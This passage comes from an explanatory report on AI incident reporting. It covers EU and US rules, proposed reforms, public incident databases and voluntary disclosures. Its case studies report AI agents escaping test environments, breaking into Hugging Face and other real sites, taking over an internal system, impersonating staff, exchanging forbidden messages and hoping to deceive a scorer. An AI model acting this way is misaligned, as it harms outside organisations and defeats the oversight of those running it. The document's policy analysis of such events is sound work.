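The refused borrower's case could be reportable under Article 73 if the bank's model had been discriminating illegally, since that would be a breach of the third kind. A single refusal caused by a typing error probably would not be. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, Article 73 depends on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk. Even with those rules in force, it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because agents practising cyberattacks in a laboratory are not among the Act's high-risk uses.

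Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but this doesn't show that Article 55 required it to, since a company may report more than the law requires.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds it less clear that OpenAI had to report the attack, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

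The case that OpenAI had a duty to report the incident is stronger than the definition alone suggests. It has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a specific deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, and the agents took private data and credentials. If the data included personal information, the attack might also have led to a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A similar escape in which the agents took nothing would be harder to fit into the definition, even if their behaviour was alarming.

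Article 55 may not cover the research model behind most of the attack. Its duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released this one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that stay inside a company. OpenAI would also struggle to claim that the whole incident is exempt, because about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

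OpenAI's other decisions suggest that it reads the duty fairly narrowly. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not filed a formal incident report on it. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

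Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported that its agents had turned a German-language wiki into a message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. But Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, had written ten days earlier that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived or which provision it came under, and this confidentiality kept outsiders from checking whether OpenAI had met a deadline.

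### The EU's inquiries

The AI Office considered OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The article cites unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

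These investigations would depend partly on the Act's exemption for research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, since they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission might then not need to decide whether the attack was a "serious incident", because it would examine OpenAI's precautions before the attack as well as its report afterwards.

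### Federal steps in the United States

The White House became involved after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted forms on a live government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a practice version of a visa form had failed to load, so the model found the real one and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which went through. In October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding that companies immediately report any incident with one of their models and repair the damage.

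Days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report incidents to federal officials. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

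Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, although the task force's demand sounds mandatory. A company that ignored the demand would risk its relationship with the government, but it is unclear whether the company would be fined.

The agencies' practices define incidents much more broadly than the state laws do. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or security measures meant to limit its task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If the main cause is an outsider's attack, such as hidden instructions in a document, the event does not count as a control incident.

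The Hugging Face attack easily fits this definition. The agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI system, which responders found on 5 July, also fits because the definition doesn't require harm to an outsider. Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before resuming. OpenAI resumed testing two days after responders found the takeover. A proper root-cause analysis before testing resumed might have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

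The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require developers to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours about unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, or loss of control of a model, even if no harm resulted. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It had not become law by the end of November.

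The bill does not define "loss of control", but the term could well include an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. The bill gives officials no power to demand documents or testimony, which is a weakness because they would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

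### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief grew partly out of the Hugging Face attack, and each of its recommendations addresses something that went wrong there.

| Recommendation | The problem in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI saw several warning signs before the attack but did not have to report them |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The attack came from a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model |
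| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI had the final say over which questions outsiders could study |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The transcripts lacked the times of individual actions, and parts of many runs were missing |
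| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A frank report could help someone sue the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI chose its own remedies, and outsiders have only its estimate of how well they would have worked |

Counting near misses as incidents, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does, would make the greatest difference to when reports are due. If such a definition had applied on 5 July, when responders discovered the takeover, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had read it promptly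 and asked OpenAI to stop the test.

Hennis notes that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the EU's Code of Practice mentions them three times. Signatories must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable, may have to update their report on the model, and must take near misses into account when identifying risks. They do not have to tell the AI Office about each one, so a regulator cannot see whether several companies are having the same kind of near miss.

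**Preserving data** matters because a short incident report is of little use if the evidence behind it is lost. SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it does not require them to keep the transcripts of a critical safety incident. The EU AI Act's logging duties cover high-risk systems, so they would not have applied to OpenAI's agents either. A useful rule would specify which records to keep: complete transcripts with the time of each action, copies of any messages between agents, the instructions and software settings, and a working snapshot of the model.

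The snapshot is the most difficult item on that list, because a model that has attacked another company may be too dangerous to leave in use. A preservation rule could let the developer keep the model in secure storage but require the developer to run approved experiments on it there for an investigator.

An independent investigation would require a legal trigger and a competent investigator. GovAI would reserve it for "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. Defining seriousness by the damage done would repeat California's problem, because the Hugging Face attack caused little measurable harm but raised important questions about how the agents came to behave that way. An investigator would also need the power to demand records, including training records, which METR and Redwood lacked.

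**A safe harbour** protects a company from some legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The EU has a weaker version in the Code, which recognises that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This might reassure a company's lawyers, but it would not by itself stop someone from using the facts in the report against the company.

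It is hard to decide how much a safe harbour should cover. If it covered the attack as well as the report, a developer could escape responsibility for breaking into Hugging Face by reporting it. A narrower rule could stop courts from using a truthful report filed promptly as evidence, while still letting Hugging Face sue using its own records. The rule should not protect false or incomplete reports. Cruise was fined $500,000 for giving the regulator a false record of the San Francisco crash, and a safe harbour should still allow such penalties.

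### The case against broad duties

A wide definition could produce more reports than anyone can read. Suppose a developer runs its agents a million times a month and an agent crosses some limit in one run out of 2,000. If every case had to be reported, that one company would file 500 reports a month, most of them probably trivial. The law would also have to specify how to count near misses. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged forbidden messages, for example, which could count as one near miss or 1,200.

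This is a good argument against requiring a separate urgent report for every case, but not against collecting the information. Arnold and Llerena propose rapid reports for the few most severe incidents and slower, periodic ones for most others. If a full report would distract staff from containing a failure, the company could send a brief notice first. Companies could also combine minor cases into anonymous totals. A regulator could then see whether a type of failure was becoming more common, but would still need a way to ask about an individual case.

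A more serious objection is that candid reports can expose companies to liability. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Without some protection, a company has a reason to let lawyers draft the report and to include as little as the law allows, and California's "short and plain statement" requirement makes it easy to leave out details.

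Companies also have legitimate reasons for confidentiality. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing the details before anyone could fix it would have helped other attackers. California's legislature gave a similar reason for exempting incident reports from the state's public-records law. But the exemption has no time limit, even though a flaw usually stops being sensitive once the affected companies have repaired it. The state's yearly summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the first summary may contain very little because no breakout has clearly met the threshold.

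Confidentiality can also keep reports from officials who could use them. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, even though the federal government is better placed to handle national security threats. California, however, lets its officials pass incident reports to the federal government, provided they consider the risks to trade secrets and security. A regulator could also warn other companies about a newly discovered flaw without naming the developer that reported it.

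The most troubling objection to a duty to report is that it can discourage companies from looking for failures. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never reads its transcripts may never have anything to report. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only by searching 141,006 stored runs. Under a broad reporting law, that search would have created legal duties and possibly led to lawsuits, while a competitor that did not search would have appeared to have no failures.

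New York's wording is slightly better because its deadline can start once a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it has not formally decided that one did. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying that decision, but it still isn't required to look for incidents. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the false tip to Philadelphia's police in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that ran from discovery would have covered only the last week or two of an 81-day delay.

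Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in tying reports to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for the assessments, since a company could avoid reporting by doing a careless assessment or none. Lawmakers could require developers to monitor agents with internet access, to search stored transcripts regularly and to record their methods. A company that reported no incidents would then have to show how many runs it had searched, and a regulator could test the search by planting a few known failures among those runs.

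## Public incident databases and voluntary reports

California and New York keep the incident reports they receive confidential, so anyone else who wants to learn from AI failures depends on public databases and on reports that organisations choose to publish. The databases list thousands of cases but seldom have enough detail to establish a cause. A voluntary report can explain much more, but its author decides what to include.

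### Two public databases

McGregor, an engineer, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, modeling it on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a case, and volunteers and staff edit the submissions. The project encourages people to submit events even if they are unsure whether the events qualify.

The short definition of an incident in the AI Incident Database's editorial guide is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". This includes near misses, and the word "alleged" is there because the editors do not rule on every factual claim. Each entry has a number, a summary of one event, and the source documents about it, often news articles, so ten articles about one crash make one entry.

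The definition of an incident requires an event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe a backlog of submissions that reported a risk but no event. They called these "issues". A "variant" is a further incident involving the same system, causes and type of harm as one already listed, so editors can attach it to the existing entry.

The database's numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 entries added since the start of May, according to one of its regular roundups (Atherton, 2026).

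The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is nearly twelve times as large, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards listed in November 2026. It collects them automatically from news articles, and it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Autonomous Trucks Tested on U.S. Highways Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), covers several companies' tests of driverless trucks in Texas, with episodes of "phantom braking" (braking for no reason) and no reported harm. An AI system wrote the summary, which does not specify which truck braked, when, or with what software.

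The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 so that countries could collect comparable information. Its 29 criteria cover the event and its harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data and input, the model, and the system's task and output. Some are mandatory and the rest optional. Optional fields make a report easier to file, particularly for a victim who has no access to the system, but a company with access may also leave them blank. The draft standard for robot recorders had the same weakness, since a maker could omit the reason for a robot's decision. According to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the framework led two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, to start work on incident standards.

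### What an entry tells an investigator

One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns Claude Opus 4.7's break-in at a real company during one of Anthropic's tests. The table compares that entry's summary with the summary of *Incident 292*, which concerns Apple's self-driving test cars.

| What an investigator needs | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apple's test cars |
|---|---|---|
| System | Named | Named only as Apple's autonomous cars |
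| Version | Model name, but no settings or surrounding software | None |
| Input | The fictional target had the same web domain as a real company | Streets near Apple's headquarters; trouble after junctions |
| Logs | None | None |
| Cause | Partial: the shared domain, and the model carried on after recognising that the target was live | None |

The Claude entry is much more useful than the Apple one because Anthropic searched its transcripts and published what it found. Outsiders reported the problems with Apple's cars, and the summary covers only what they could see, which was the cars bumping into kerbs and drifting out of their lanes. An investigator could not tell from it whether the cameras, the map or the steering software was at fault.

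Even the better entry could mislead readers. It is dated 30 July 2026, but the break-in cannot have happened then because Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests a week earlier. The AI Incident Database defines reporting lag as the gap between an incident's date and its first published report. A lag calculated from 30 July would leave out the time the transcripts went unread.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable about the cause, the extent and severity of the harm, and the technical details of the system. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim, citing work by Richards, Benn and Zilka, find that independent databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat. Editors can mark a cause as unknown, but they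 cannot supply logs that the company never released.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. A database built from press coverage has neither figure. Its count depends on three things:

entries = uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database

Consider two invented chatbots:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
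| Uses | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failures per million uses | 100 | 10 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Share that reach the database | 5% | 20% |
| Entries | 5 | 20 |

Chatbot B is ten times as reliable but has four times as many entries, because more people use it and journalists follow it more closely.

Trends over time have the same problem. Atherton warns that the editors' work produces clusters of reports. The batch from May to July 2026 included a concentration of reports from Kosovo and some entries from older coverage, so a jump in that quarter does not mean more systems failed then. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall because AI became safer or because newspapers printed more articles about other AI topics, such as company profits.

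Aviation has better figures for some hazards. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, 1,000 reports imply about 1,100 collisions, and flight records supply the number of flights needed to calculate a collision rate.

Two independent lists of AI incidents would allow a similar correction. If one list had 100 incidents, the other had 50, and 25 appeared on both, the first list would contain half of the second's incidents, and the true total would be about 200. But the two main databases draw on the press. An incident that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both, so their overlap would make them look more complete than they are.

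### What other industries do

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system in terms of seven choices. The table applies these to the AI Incident Database and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, aviation's best-known confidential scheme.

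| Choice | AI Incident Database | Aviation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone, to a non-profit organisation | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety and rights | Safety |
| How far the risk went | Near misses and harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
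| Who knows the reporter's name | The database credits its top submitters publicly | NASA, until it has processed the report |
| What happens next | Publication | Safety alerts and a public database without names |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. A system can aim at learning or at accountability for harm, but Wei and Heim found few that do both well. People are less likely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that might fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. Eight of the nine industries have something besides an independent database.

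They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because no one group sees everything. In a study of an emergency department, staff reported most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers reported others. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Reports of pesticide poisoning come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. AI resembles pesticides more than aviation, since the company that makes a model may never hear from the people the model harms. But most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society rather than from the companies or agencies that hold the logs.

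### Why pilots report their own mistakes

NASA has run the aviation scheme for the FAA since 1976 and receives around 100,000 reports a year. The scheme's rules make it safer for a pilot to report than to keep quiet. NASA, which cannot punish anyone, returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details before it publishes anything. The FAA's own regulations bar it from using the reports for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

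The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46 gives pilots an incentive to report. A pilot who files a report within ten days of a violation can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

AI lacks most of these conditions. The new state laws send reports to authorities that answer to the same governments that impose the fines. Engineers at AI companies have no licence, so a promise not to suspend one would not encourage them to report. Removing names would also give little protection, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train the most advanced models. If an anonymous report had said that agents escaped from a cyber test, readers could have narrowed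 its source to a handful of companies.

The larger difference is that a pilot mainly fears the FAA, which can promise leniency, while an AI company also fears private lawsuits, which a regulator cannot waive. McGregor gives this as the main reason companies have not contributed to a shared record, since a candid account can become evidence against them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending the outcome.

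McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. McGregor also suggests that governments start with security incidents, since they already have working arrangements for sharing software vulnerabilities. This advice is realistic and would probably make products safer. But a system designed to keep damaging records out of court also keeps them from the people harmed, like the plaintiffs in the Tesla case who had to recover the crash data themselves.

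### Reporting flaws before anyone is hurt

Outsiders can also report a flaw in a system before it causes an incident. If the bank's model deducts 12 points for living in one postal district, that flaw is a condition of the model from the day it is installed, but an incident occurs only when the bank refuses someone because of it. A researcher who could query the model might find the flaw before then.

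Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes to make such reports routine for general-purpose models:

- **A standard report and rules of conduct.** Providers could reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency more quickly, and researchers would know what testing was acceptable.
- **Disclosure programmes with legal protection.** Software companies already invite outsiders to report security holes, sometimes for a reward. AI providers would accept a wider range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
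- **A way to share reports.** A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, so a central body would pass the report to everyone affected.

Flaw reports can be more useful to an investigator than most incident entries, because the researcher chose the input, kept the output and can repeat the test. The provider can also check the result on its own copy. Flaw reports are weaker evidence of harm, since a flaw that took a specialist a week to find may never affect an ordinary user. The programmes would also miss failures that don't show up when someone tests the model alone, such as a loan officer who approves everything.

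### Two reports on the same incident

Some organisations have begun to publish reports that no law clearly requires. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI investigated its own models and published the findings itself, so readers have no second account to compare them with.

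In November, two organisations published separate accounts of the same failure. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, had run an evaluation in which agents interfered with the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October and reports that the agents impersonated Epoch AI staff but accessed no private data.

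Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, summarises both accounts. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents went to Epoch's site to look for benchmark answers that did not exist. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy, but they recognised it and returned to the real site twice. Trajectory also disclosed that there had been a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

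Each organisation had information that the other lacked. Epoch could check whether anyone had reached its private data, but could not tell from its records what instructions the agents had received. Trajectory knew the instructions and its own staffing, which bear directly on the cause. An outsider who had read only Epoch's report might have blamed the model alone. A second record also makes it harder to leave something out, as in the Uber crash, where investigators compared Uber's data with Volvo's.

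Epoch proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI models:

| Standard | How it bears on this incident |
|---|---|
| Informed consent before a test | Epoch could have refused, or agreed on a safe copy of its site |
| Active monitoring during it | Staff could have stopped the agents when they first returned to the live site |
| Full reporting afterwards | Both organisations did this |

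Consent is the hardest part of the standard to apply. A tester can ask one website's owner for consent, but an agent with open internet access may reach thousands of sites, so in practice testers would have to block every site whose owner had not agreed. The UK AI Security Institute's test in July would not have met the standard, because the agent pressured a maintainer who had not agreed to take part.

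Neely argues that both organisations were candid because each was certain the other would publish, and compares such reports to the private ship inspections that came before government regulation. Neely concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The argument also assumes that the affected party knows what happened and who did it. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations that its models had broken into, neither had noticed the break-in, and without Anthropic's disclosure neither side would have reported it.

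### Failures outside the largest developers

Epoch and Trajectory are small, but the agents in that test ran on frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise an October memo about failures further from the leading companies. The memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, under which the duty to report depends partly on the resources used to train a model.

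They argue that this misses much of the risk from agents, which depends on how independently an agent acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No frontier developer would have been able to observe such a worm.

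Open models complicate reporting because a developer can no longer see what its model does once other people download and run it. If the bank ran its credit decisions on a downloaded model, the bank would hold the transcripts, a contractor might have written the instructions, and the developer would know nothing about a wrongful refusal. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain from developer to user, much as the pesticide system does.

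The memo also warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. The concern has some basis, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to deceive a scorer, but the investigators saw no sign that the model helping the investigators lied. The memo's claim that no standards exist for AI incidents is somewhat overstated, given the OECD's framework and the work at ETSI and ISO, but companies do not yet have a settled format for incident reports or the analysis that should follow them.

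The memo's last proposals concern incentives. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they call for infrastructure that makes reports cheaper to file. A small firm without a legal department might otherwise never file one. They also want strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest, which would require an evaluator that investigated its own test, as Trajectory did, to disclose who was paying for the work.
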